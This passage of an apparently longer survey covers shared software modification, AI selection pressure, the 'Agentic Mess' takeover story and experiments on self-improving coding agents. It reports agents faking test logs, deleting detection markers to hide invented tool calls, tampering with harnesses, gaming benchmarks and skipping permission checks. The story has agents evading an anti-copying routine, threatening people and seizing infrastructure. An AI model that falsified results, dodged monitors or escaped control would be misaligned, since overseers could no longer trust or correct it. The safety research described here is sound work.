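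Meneely and Williams (2009), in *Secure Open Source Collaboration*, tested the two views on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Using Red Hat's version, they compared the number of developers who had changed each file with the known security vulnerabilities. Files that nine or more developers had changed were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as the rest. In 2010 they added two more open-source projects, the PHP programming language and the network tool Wireshark. In all three projects, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable.

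Meneely's 2011 dissertation, *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, gives the numbers behind these ratios, using updated kernel data. Of the files with nine or more developers, 44.4% had a known vulnerability, compared with 2.9% of the others. However, this group seems to have contained only about sixty of the 10,454 files, and it accounted for only 9.5% of the vulnerable files.

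The results don't show that extra developers cause vulnerabilities. Vulnerable kernel files had received an average of 14 changes each, compared with 4 for the others, and a file that needs constant work because it is complicated or important may have both more developers and more bugs. The data also include only the vulnerabilities that somebody found, so files with many readers could look worse because those readers found more of the vulnerabilities. These studies counted the people who changed a file, whereas Raymond's claim also covers those who only read or test it.

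Some later work comes closer to that claim. Meneely, Rodriguez Tejeda and colleagues (2014) analysed 159,254 code reviews from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Files with more reviewers were again more likely to be vulnerable, even after allowing for file size, perhaps because people call in more reviewers when a change looks risky. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had reviewed security fixes before. In a five-year study of a Cisco networking product, Meneely, Rotella and Williams (2011) found that larger teams and steady growth preceded better quality, while accelerating growth preceded worse quality. A project that suddenly receives changes from thousands of coding agents would be an extreme case of accelerating growth, although nobody knows whether a result about human teams applies to agents.

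### The problem of many hands

In the unilateralist's curse, somebody misjudges a change, but harm can also result when every change is reasonable. Suppose three modifiers, who may never have heard of one another, each make a change that passes its tests. One gives an agent a memory that lasts between tasks. Another lets it run commands without asking, because the constant questions annoy users. The third makes it retry failed commands up to fifty times. The agent then reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to delete files, saves the instruction in its memory and keeps trying to carry it out.

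The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). Because many officials contribute to a government decision in many ways, it is hard even in principle to say who is responsible for it. We normally blame people when they helped to cause a harm and could have foreseen and avoided it. In the example, all three modifiers helped to cause the harm, but each contribution was small and none of them could easily have foreseen the whole harm. As the number of contributors grows, each one bears less responsibility, even though the harm is no smaller.

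The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her cases is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to at least six patients in the 1980s. Programming errors, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and confusing error messages all contributed, and different people were responsible for each. Nissenbaum's concern was practical as well as moral, because people who don't expect to be held accountable for a harm have less reason to prevent it.

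Thompson argued that individuals should still be held to account for their own part, including any failure to fix an arrangement they could see was causing harm. In software, this would put more of the responsibility on whoever combines the parts and publishes the result, since that person is best placed to test them together. This is harder to apply to AI contributors, because blaming an agent achieves nothing and the person who started it may never have read its changes. Whether the law could hold that person liable is a separate question.

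### Which versions spread

Even if most modifiers are careful, their versions may not be the ones that people use. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection needs only variation, some resemblance between generations, and differences in how well variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions if modifiers produce many versions, build on earlier ones and copy some more than others. Selection then favours whatever gets a system copied, which may not be good behaviour. Hendrycks expects competition between companies and between armies to reward systems that deceive people or gain power when this helps them win.

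A version of an agent that skips safety checks can become the most common one even if its advantage is small. Suppose that 1% of the agents in use skip the checks, and that people copy this version 10% more often in each generation than the careful version because it finishes tasks sooner. It will outnumber the careful version after about 49 generations, which is less than a year if a generation lasts a week.

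One objection is that humans choose which AI systems to keep. People bred wolves into dogs, and they can likewise stop using an agent that deletes their files. They can also redesign an AI system deliberately, which natural selection cannot do. Hendrycks answers that competition limits this choice, because a company that rejects a ruthless but effective system may lose to one that accepts it.

Each side seems right about a different kind of harm. If an agent damages its own user's work, the user will notice and switch, so selection favours the better-behaved version. But the user has little reason to switch if the agent harms strangers or the damage takes years to appear. Users also choose based on what they can see, which favours agents that appear careful, even if they aren't. The objection that users' choices favour better-behaved versions is much weaker if agents can copy themselves,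 because a version could then spread without anyone choosing it.

### The "Agentic Mess" scenario

"Agentic Mess" is a short story that participants in the eighth AI Safety Camp, a research programme, wrote to illustrate how an AI could get out of control. It puts these arguments into one sequence, which makes it easier to see which step each one supports, but as fiction it is not evidence.

In the story, open-source developers have built thousands of specialised agents that send tasks to one another. A small group decides to release an agent that can edit its own control logic and tools. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because other groups could also have released such an agent and only one had to. As precautions, the group tests the agent in a closed environment and adds a routine to stop it from running copies of itself.

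Once the new agent is connected to the others, it treats the errors from this routine as a bug and gets around them with help from an outside language model. The problem of many hands applies here because the group wrote the routine, other people built the network, and a company ran the model that supplied the workaround.

The group discovers that copies are running outside its server and warns the public. Other developers find and delete some of them, as Raymond would predict, and detection programs work for a while. The group withholds the full source code because it fears that someone will release the agent again. This reduces the risk of repeating the unilateralist's curse, but it also means that fewer people can read the code. The copies differ slightly, and those that the detectors miss go on to multiply. Hendrycks's argument applies well here, and the objection about human choice fails,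 because people trying to delete the agents are unintentionally selecting the ones that hide best.

The agents later break into servers, bribe and threaten people, and take control of most of the world's technical infrastructure. None of the arguments about many people and AIs changing the same software makes these events likely. They require agents to become far more capable, at first by editing their own scaffolds, and the writers acknowledge that they were speculating about how far the agents could improve.

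## Experiments in which coding agents rewrite themselves

Since 2023, researchers have built a series of programs to measure how far an agent can improve by editing its own scaffold. In most of them, a coding agent edits a copy of its own source code, and the edited version attempts a set of programming tasks. The model inside the agent stays the same. Ren and colleagues explain in their survey that earlier self-modifying programs had to search through a vast space of low-level code or raw weights. A language model can instead read a program written for people and suggest a change that has some chance of working.

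In 2023, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues built an early example, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP). It started as a short program that prompted a language model for several improved versions of another program and kept the best one. The researchers then ran it on its own code. Later versions did better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. In the Self-Improving Coding Agent, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison described in 2025, the best version so far always makes the next edit. The agent's score on a sample of SWE-bench tasks rose from 17% to 53%.

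### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test in place of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires. Its system, the DGM, starts from one deliberately simple agent with two tools, one that runs commands and one that views files and overwrites them whole. The system archives every descendant that works and can return to any of them later.

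A cycle begins with the choice of a parent. Each agent i in the archive gets a weight:

wᵢ = sᵢ / (1 + nᵢ), where sᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5)))

Here αᵢ is the share of benchmark tasks the agent solves and nᵢ is the number of working children it has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solves half the tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become the next parent.

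A separate model, OpenAI's o1, then looks for a weakness in the parent. It receives the parent's code, the log of a task the parent failed, the code change it submitted, and the benchmark's tests with their results. From these, o1 writes a request for one improvement, in the style of an issue on a software project's tracker. Its instructions specify an improvement that would help with any codebase. Since o1 sees tests that are hidden from the agent, it could have passed answers on. Zhang and colleagues inspected the logs and edits and found no sign of that, though the agents did cheat in other ways.

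The parent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, edits its own code as it would for any other programming request. The resulting child first attempts ten benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts fifty more. On SWE-bench, a child attempts another 140 tasks if it solves more than 40% of the first sixty and ranks among the two best in the archive.

The DGM stores the child if it runs and can still edit a codebase, even if it scored lower than its parent. This check is far looser than requiring a proof, and looser than accepting only higher scores, but only 51.3% of the children in the SWE-bench run passed it, because many edits broke the agent.

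### What the DGM gained

After 80 cycles, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. The best open-source agent whose results the SWE-bench team had reproduced was designed by hand and scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The same agent had scored 38.0% on the fifty Polyglot tasks that the system used to compare candidates. Scores on the tasks used for selection can be too high, because whichever of several dozen agents does best on fifty tasks probably owes some of its lead to luck.

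Most of the edits that helped would be familiar to a programmer. One let the agent view a chosen range of lines in a file. Another let it replace a single passage, and returned an error if the passage was missing or appeared more than once. A third made the agent try again, up to three times, if its proposed fix was empty or changed only test files. Later versions produced several solutions, used a model to pick the best, and kept a record of earlier attempts for use in the next one.

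The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on sixty tasks cost about $350, so testing the forty or so working child agents would have cost roughly $14,000, about two-thirds of the total.

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with a part removed or changed.

| Version | How it works | SWE-bench | Polyglot (fifty tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | Agents from across the archive edit themselves | 50.0% | 38.0% |
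| No self-improvement | The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Best agent only | The top scorer in the archive is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive | The latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 of the 30 points. Letting improved agents make further improvements, the recursive part, added the other 11. The archive seems to have mattered more, since without it one bad edit held back every later version. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company that took part in the work, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that some weak ancestors introduced features behind later breakthroughs. In the winning lineage, the agents from cycles 4 and 56 scored lower than their parents.

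These comparisons are not quite fair, because the full system cost more than twice as much to run as the versions without self-improvement or an archive, which cost about $10,000 each. The SWE-bench figures also appear to come from one run of each version. On Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues ran the full system three times, and it averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so that result is fairly stable.

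The improved scaffolds also helped other models, but by very different amounts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 19.0% on SWE-bench with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the one the DGM developed on that benchmark. The scaffold that the DGM developed on Polyglot, using OpenAI's o3-mini for the tests, raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%. An edit that makes up for one model's weakness may do little for a model without that weakness.

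### Better choices of parent and edit

The DGM judges a possible parent mainly by its own test score, but a good coder may have poor descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which also counts the descendants' results. Suppose agent A solves 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants solve 20 of 80, while agent B solves 9 of 20 and its descendants solve 48 of 80. Judged by its own score, A looks better. With the descendants included, A's line has solved 32 of 100 and B's has solved 57, so the HGM usually edits B. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, give the rule. For each agent, the system draws a random number from the distribution

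Beta(κ(1 + successes), κ(1 + failures))

and edits the agent with the highest draw. The constant κ controls how closely the draws cluster around the observed success rate. An agent with few results has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a turn even if its early results are poor.

Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, ran both systems three times on sixty tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software jobs. Scores started at 60.0% and rose to an average of 86.7% for the DGM and 88.3% for the HGM. That difference is only one task in sixty, but the HGM took 15.7 hours and the DGM took 43.2. Each system ran roughly 800 tests, but the HGM spread them over more than twice as many edits.

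In both systems, agents in one branch of the family tree cannot easily use discoveries made in another. Group-Evolving Agents, which Weng, Antoniades and colleagues introduced in 2026, selects a group of parents and pools their records so that each child can draw on what the whole group has tried. They reported scores of 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the earlier self-modifying approach, and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 68.3%. SWE-bench Verified is the subset of SWE-bench tasks that people had checked, and the DGM's SWE-bench tasks also came from it.

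The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses parents the same way as the HGM but changes the evidence the agent gets for each edit. In earlier systems, the agent saw a record of one failed task. Here it can also see two of its own attempts at different tasks, or another lineage's attempt at the same task. Comparing failures should narrow down the cause. For example, if a failed task depends on six parts of the scaffold and one is faulty, a random guess finds the fault one time in six. If the same fault made a second task fail, and that task uses only two of the six parts, a guess between those two finds the fault one time in two.

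Liu and colleagues prove this advantage on the assumption that the comparisons correctly identify the fault. Their simulation takes the size of the advantage as an input, so it can't show how often two real failures share a cause. The benchmark results are better evidence. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small model, changes to the scaffold alone raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold reached 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

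### Improvement without benchmark scores

Ren and colleagues tested whether an agent could choose among edits without running any benchmark tasks. Their method, ELITE, prompts the model for seven improvements to the current agent and applies each one to a separate copy. Simple programs check that each copy compiles, starts and keeps the required tools. The model then reads the copies that pass, decides which changes fit together and writes them into a single new agent. In one case it combined a change that let the agent read a command's complete output with another that reported whether the command had failed.

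The next table shows average results over three runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and the HGM used their scores on the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their edits. None of the three methods practised on the other two benchmarks.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
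| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The DGM gained almost 27 points on the tasks it practised on and nothing on the others, so its improvements seem to have been specific to the practice tasks. This conflicts with the original DGM experiments, in which the agent that developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice its starting score. Perhaps the first agents lacked such basic tools that almost any fix helped on every task, while with a stronger model most of the remaining gains are specialised. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the DGM did gain six points on SWE-bench Verified but still none on Polyglot, in a single run.

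Another ELITE experiment isolates the effect of practice. Ren and colleagues kept the seven children, but instead of combining their changes, they chose the child that scored highest on thirty SWE-bench Pro tasks. The final SWE-bench Pro score rose to 91.7%, but the Polyglot score was 62.0%, lower than the original agent's. This was also a single run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

ELITE relies on a model's reading of code, and Chen and colleagues rank a model's assessment of its own work as the weakest kind of signal for self-improvement. The mechanical checks seem to largely make up for that weakness. When Ren and colleagues removed them, all three scores ended lower than they started. In one run they examined more closely, six of the first seven children scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the other scored 3.3%. The model's judgement may matter less when most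 options are good and a test that takes little compute removes the broken ones.

Cost affects who can modify agents. A DGM run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 in 2025. The newer run cost $45, which a student could afford, though it used different tasks, a cheaper model and fewer edits.

### An editable improvement procedure

The DGM can't change the step in which o1 reads a failure and requests an improvement. People wrote that step for coding, so it is poorly suited to improving an agent that does something else. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the step inside the program that the agent can edit. A hyperagent has a task agent, which does the job, and a meta agent, which can edit both the task agent and itself. At the start, the meta agent's only instruction is to modify any part of the code.

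This made no clear difference in programming, where the median score over five runs rose from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark, a gain similar to the original DGM's. A difference did appear in two other fields. In one, the agent read a machine-learning paper and predicted whether a conference had accepted it. In the other, it wrote a reward function, the scoring rule used to train a simulated four-legged robot. The agents practised on making the robot walk and were then tested on making it raise its body as high as possible.

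| Agent | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM that people adapted to the new fields | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Existing human-designed solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper decisions because it didn't give its answers in the required form, and a coin toss would have been right about half the time, so the rise from zero overstates the improvement. The hyperagents' lead over the adapted DGM was not statistically significant in either field. The more interesting result is that they matched a system that people had adapted by hand. On the robot task, they almost always found that the robot should jump, while the adapted DGM often only made it stand tall.

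Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the agents had become better at improving agents. They took meta agents from these runs, stopped them from changing further, and gave each one fifty attempts to build a program that grades solutions to olympiad maths problems. They measured the gain as the best new program's test score minus the starting score. The experienced meta agents gained 0.630, while an untrained one gained 0.0, as did the agents from the adapted DGM. Transferring only the meta agent gave almost the full gain, 0.620, while transferring only the task agent gave 0.100. So the useful part was the way of making improvements. This result is the strongest evidence in these experiments for recursive self-improvement in the middle sense, where a change makes the system better at making further changes.

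The habits that the meta agents carried over included keeping a table of scores across versions and writing notes to their successors. In one note, a meta agent reported that the latest version had accepted 94% of papers and that its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. The agent attributed this to an overcorrection in the previous edit and proposed stricter grounds for rejection.

Experience helped the system early on, but there is little sign that it improved its final performance. In a longer test of 200 rounds, in which the meta agents could keep changing, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.640 in maths grading and the inexperienced ones 0.610. That difference was not statistically significant either.

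### Whether the gains accelerate

For improvement to be self-accelerating, each round of edits would have to make the next more productive, by enough to outweigh the tendency for the easiest fixes to come first. Zhang and colleagues write that their Hyperagents results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement", and the other experiments don't establish it either. In the ELITE run mentioned above, the first accepted edit raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the remaining eight generations added five points. Progress was steadier when Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established human-designed scaffold, with the stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% with the first accepted edit, to 80.0% with the third and to 83.3% with the sixth, but six edits are too few to show a trend.

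The tests make it hard to see whether self-improvement is accelerating. An agent that already solves 93.3% of Polyglot can gain at most 6.7 more points, however good it becomes at editing itself. The runs were also short, with the DGM stopping after 80 cycles and ELITE after ten, so they might not show a slow compounding effect or a later plateau. People also fixed the rules for choosing parent agents and scoring their children before the runs began, although Zhang and colleagues report early attempts to let hyperagents change how parents are chosen.

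The frozen model is probably the most important limit. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the unedited agent solved 64.0% of a sample from SWE-bench Verified. The DGM's best agent had solved 50.0% of a different sample with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after two weeks of self-modification. A newer model can therefore improve results more than a whole run of scaffold edits. The Opus 5.5 result suggests that the two kinds of progress can add up, but a scaffold can only make better use of abilities the model already has. Zhang and colleagues suggested in the DGM paper that an agent could eventually rewrite the script that trains its own model, but they left this for later because of the computing it would require.

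### Agents that edit training code

Other systems already edit the code used to train models, although the agent editing it isn't usually the model being trained. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues described in 2025, starts with a program and an automatic way to score it. Gemini models propose changes, and the system runs and scores each new version, keeping good ones in a database as starting points for further changes. Unlike the DGM, AlphaEvolve mostly edits programs other than its own. It can only work on problems where a computer can score the solutions.

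One of those programs divides up large matrix multiplications, which take up much of a model's training. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made this operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. In another project, it found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. These are the company's own figures, but they come from real use rather than a benchmark.

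In the Gemini case, a model helped speed up the training of its successors, but this feedback loop is weak so far. If each of ten generations cut training time by another 1%, the total reduction would be less than 10%. The savings are still valuable at Google's scale, and shorter training could let researchers run more experiments, but neither effect amounts to runaway growth.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a much smaller system called autoresearch in March 2026. A person writes instructions in plain English, and a coding agent edits one script that trains a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and measures its prediction error on text kept out of training. If the error falls, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it; otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent may not change the code that measures the error.

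Karpathy reported that about 700 experiments over two days produced some twenty useful changes. Together they cut the time needed to train a larger model to the level of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. Five-minute runs favour changes that help a small model learn quickly, and these may not help a big one, so the test on a larger model matters. But GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so the result is little evidence of whether an agent could do the same for a leading company's models.

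The NanoGPT speedrun, which Keller Jordan started in 2024, is a public contest to train a GPT-2-sized model to a fixed level of error as quickly as possible on eight graphics processors. Many people can work on the problem because the script is short and the score is a single number. Each record holder publishes the new script, and others build on it. This cut the training time from 45 minutes to under three in about a year. People made most of the early improvements. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues turned the records into a test for AI agents, which struggled to reproduce known improvements even with detailed hints. Those agents ran on models that are now old.

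Karpathy proposed pooling the work of agents, as SETI@home pooled volunteers' computers to search radio signals for signs of extraterrestrial life. A volunteer project called autoresearch@home took up the idea, with agents on different people's machines sharing their results and building on the best script so far. Anyone can rerun a proposed change and check its score, so contributors don't have to trust one another's claims that a change works. But the score doesn't measure what else the change does, and if every agent keeps testing against the same held-out text, some of the accepted changes will have scored well by chance.

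## Experiments on whether safety survives repeated self-editing

The experiments with the DGM and its successors mostly measured how many tasks an agent could solve. An edit that raises that number can also make the agent less safe, and later versions then inherit the fault. Researchers have begun to measure how such faults arise, how long they last and what removes them.

The most detailed work on how long safety lasts under repeated self-editing is *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a different group from the one that built the DGM. They studied programs that must have permission before they act, and followed each one through many rounds of editing.

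### A stored permission

An agent asks a service for permission before every protected action, such as opening a confidential file. An edit then makes the agent store the answer and ask again only if the version number of its access token, the digital pass it shows the service, has changed. The experiment counted a full check as 12 units of work and looking up the version number as one, so the edit saves a lot of work whenever the agent repeats a request. The edit is safe as long as every loss of permission changes the version number. The edited agent passes all its tests.

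The service then adds delegation, which lets one user pass access on to another. Suppose a manager has given an assistant access to the file, and the agent works for the assistant. If the company withdraws the manager's access, the assistant should lose access too. But the assistant's token has not changed, so the agent finds the same version number and keeps opening the file. The original, slower program does not open the file, because it checks the current permission every time.

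Zhang, Wang and colleagues had language models edit small programs of this kind over many generations. In each generation, the model received a program, the full rules it had to follow and some test results. The researchers asked the model to lower running costs or, in some runs, make the code clearer, without changing the rules. The model wrote two new versions, and a validation gate tested them alongside the current one. Each test was a stream of requests mixed with events such as a withdrawn permission. A separate record tracked what the program did, so a program could not pass by hiding an unauthorised action or by refusing every request.

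In 72 histories, each a complete run from one starting program, the researchers introduced a new kind of dependency after four generations, either delegation or a rule that let a file's classification rise above the agent's clearance. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 became unsafe, although they had passed all the earlier tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs tended to fail at permitted work instead, while Qwen3 Coder's stayed correct, as did all the original programs. This doesn't show that GPT is the riskier editor in general, because in another experiment on Casbin, a real access-control program, unsafe versions persisted with Sonnet as the editor.

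### Old scores that keep an unsafe version in use

When the system only edited and retested the current version, it repaired the unsafe programs within one generation. Problems arose with archives like the DGM's, where a version that scored high under the old rules can keep that score and stay at the top.

To test this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues used parts of the DGM's code and OpenEvolve, an open-source system that evolves programs. They ran 48 histories and introduced the new dependency after eight edits. In 22 histories, the stored scores kept the same unsafe program in first place up to the hundredth edit, even though each of those archives also held a correct program.

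In one of these histories, the program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108. It would have scored zero under the new tests, but the system never retested it. The archive already held correct versions from the ninth and thirteenth edits. When the researchers retested every stored program and recorded the new scores, the system switched to the version from the thirteenth edit before the model had written any more code.

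The next table compares histories continued from the same archives with and without a refresh. The independent tests used combinations of events that were new to both the editing model and the selection process.

| 48 histories after 60 edits | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the updated tests | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the updated tests | 7 | 48 |
| Unsafe on the independent tests | 25 | 3 |
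| Fully correct on the independent tests | 6 | 43 |

Programs that were neither unsafe nor fully correct did nothing unauthorised but failed at some permitted work.

One of the three programs that remained unsafe stored a separate decision for each request but only one version number for all of them. After a permission changed, checking request A updated the shared number, which made the old decision about request B look current. The updated tests didn't include that sequence of events. Refreshing the scores therefore fixes the problem of old results but doesn't reveal faults that no test covers.

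Which program the system retests also matters. In the 72 histories, retesting only the version that the model would edit next made no difference to the outcome, and 22 histories still ended with an unsafe program in use. Retesting the version about to run reduced this number to zero on the updated tests and two on the independent ones. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), a survey of self-improving scaffolds, likewise warns that archives can retain unsafe versions unless someone retests them, and adds that a scaffold must never control its own permissions, tests or logs.

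### When every replacement fails

A validation gate also needs a rule for what to run when no version passes. Let A be the set of versions that pass, out of the current one and the two new ones. A common-sense rule, which the researchers call "keep", is:

next version = the best version in A, if A contains any; otherwise the current version

If A is empty, the current version has failed its tests too, so the system keeps running a program it has just found to be unsafe. The approach looks cautious because it never installs a change that failed.

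A follow-up with 198 histories began using the full set of tests at the fourth generation. Unsafe programs still ran in 346 generations after that, and in each case the current version and both proposals had failed the tests. These cases came from only nine starting programs, and all but one involved Qwen3 Coder, so 346 is a poor guide to how common the problem is.

The researchers also gave GPT and Sonnet the same 42 failed programs to repair. GPT's first two proposals both failed for six programs, and Sonnet's both failed for eight. In all 14 cases, the keep rule left an unsafe program running. A rule that returned to the original program made all 14 safe, but this follows almost by definition because the original was correct. The experiment is useful because it shows that even strong editing models sometimes fail to produce a program that passes.

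### Rollback and editing from the original version

Rolling back to the last version that passed its tests can fail if the rules have changed since then. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran that version from each of the 72 histories under the new rules, 20 of the programs were unsafe and another 15 made other mistakes. They therefore used "validated rollback", which returns to an earlier version only if it passes the current tests, and pauses the program if none does.

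Pauses were brief in their experiment. In 24 histories, they introduced a rule that made every stored version wrong, including the original. The model produced a working repair within one generation in 23 of them and within two in the other. A paused program does no useful work, and a longer pause might tempt people to switch it back on.

The system also has to choose which version the model edits next. Three weaker models, including Qwen3 Coder, spent six generations repairing 42 failed programs. Fourteen were still unsafe when the models edited the failed program, compared with one when they edited the original. Qwen accounted for most of the difference, and GPT repaired all 42 either way. A mistaken assumption in a failed program probably carries over to the next version unless the editing model is good enough to detect it.

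The main study used the same three weaker models and 288 starting points across four kinds of task. The table shows the programs in use after twelve generations when the researchers asked for lower costs. In the first two rows, the full set of tests began only in the fourth generation.

| Method | Unsafe | Fully correct | Average cost saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current version | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
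| Edit the original version | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
| Block unauthorised actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Validated rollback | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Run all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The extra savings in the top row are partly illusory, because a third of those programs were not fully correct and some achieved their savings by skipping necessary checks. Blocking unauthorised actions kept every program safe but did not repair faulty code, so 35 programs still failed to do work they should have done.

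When the model edited the original version instead of the current one, programs became unsafe about as often but recovered more often. Among the 72 histories in which a program needed a user's consent, 63 became unsafe at some point, compared with 61 when the model edited the current version. By the end, seven were still unsafe, compared with 48.

The savings in the table exclude the cost of testing. When each version handled only one batch of work, testing cost more than the edits saved. With a hundred batches per version, validated rollback still cut total costs by about 35%. This kind of safety is therefore easier to justify for software that runs often than for an agent that rewrites itself after every few tasks.

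The tasks were artificial, and every history began with a correct program, a complete statement of the rules and reliable tests, which real projects seldom have. The editing model also stayed fixed, so the results don't cover an agent that changes how it edits. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also tested agents in a more realistic setting, handling airline and retail customers. After a customer withdrew consent, agents that had edited themselves for efficiency proposed an unauthorised change in 14 of 168 tests, compared with 16 before any editing. The experiments therefore show how a failure can persist, but they give no reliable estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use.

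### Agents that game their own measure

The permission experiments kept the tests out of the agent's reach, but agents in the DGM were able to interfere with a measurement. Sakana AI describes one that wrote a false log, which made it look as if the agent had run a project's tests and passed them, when it had never run them. The log became part of the text that the model read next, so the agent then treated its changes as tested.

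In the DGM paper, Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this through self-modification. They gave each agent three programming tasks and scored it from 0 to 2. An agent earned up to one point for showing no sign of invented tool use, and more if it also used real tools throughout. To detect invented tool calls, the scaffold added special markers to the record of every real one. If the markers appeared in the model's ordinary text, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one.

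Over 150 cycles, the best honest agent reached 1.67, partly by finding and deleting invented tool output. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could go on inventing results without the detector finding them. The researchers caught this because the DGM's archive keeps a traceable record of every change. They had also hidden the detection code from the agents, and found that agents gamed the score this way more often when they could see the code.

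That case was easy to spot because a very short lineage had produced a perfect score. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) looked for less obvious cases by having an AI model read the changes from published runs of several systems. The model flagged at least one problem in 63.1% of the DGM's iterations, 73.6% of Hyperagents' and 18.3% of AFlow's, a system that searches for better sequences of model calls. Some of these problems persisted in the best agent's lineage.

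These percentages are probably too high as estimates of cheating. Wang and colleagues count any edit that breaks one of seven conditions, such as keeping records complete, whatever the reason for the edit. In a test with known answers, the AI auditor also flagged about 6% of harmless edits. If these errors are independent, an iteration with ten harmless edits has a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. However, the auditor also missed about a quarter of the bad edits, which lowers the percentages.

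*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that even without tampering or an adversary, a benchmark score can rise with every accepted update while true performance falls. The proof uses a benchmark with a time limit. For example, suppose one version solves two tasks within the limit and eight more with extra time, while its successor solves three within the limit and no more with extra time. The benchmark score rises from two to three, but the number of tasks the agent can solve falls from ten to three. A later test with a longer limit would reveal the loss.

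An early version of *SpecBench* (2026) gives some idea of how often agents that repeatedly optimise code raise their score without improving on the real task. This happened in 73.8% of attempts to speed up programs for graphics processors and 46.8% of attempts at a set of algorithm problems. Asking the agent to criticise its own work reduced the graphics figure by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but did not help consistently on the algorithm problems.

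Self-improvement doesn't always make agents more likely to game their tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrote itself over eight days. It could see one set of scores while it worked, but the system accepted a rewrite only if results improved on data hidden from the agent. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of gaming fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for an agent that people had developed over two years. The researchers work for Weco AI, which makes these agents, and the figures come from a single run. Even so, the fall makes sense, because the system rejected edits that raised only the visible score.

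*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) suggests that when an agent is allowed to change its own tests, people should score one fixed group of versions with the old tests, the new tests and a protected reference. They could then see which decisions the new tests change and whether those decisions agree with independent results. But hiding or protecting the tests does not help if the tasks are bad. Roesner and Kohno found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) that contaminated evaluation tasks can leave lasting faults in later versions of a self-modifying agent.

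### Misevolution

Many self-improving agents keep whatever changes help with their work, without any test for safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls the resulting unintended loss of safe behaviour "misevolution". It requires no attacker and no harmful training material.

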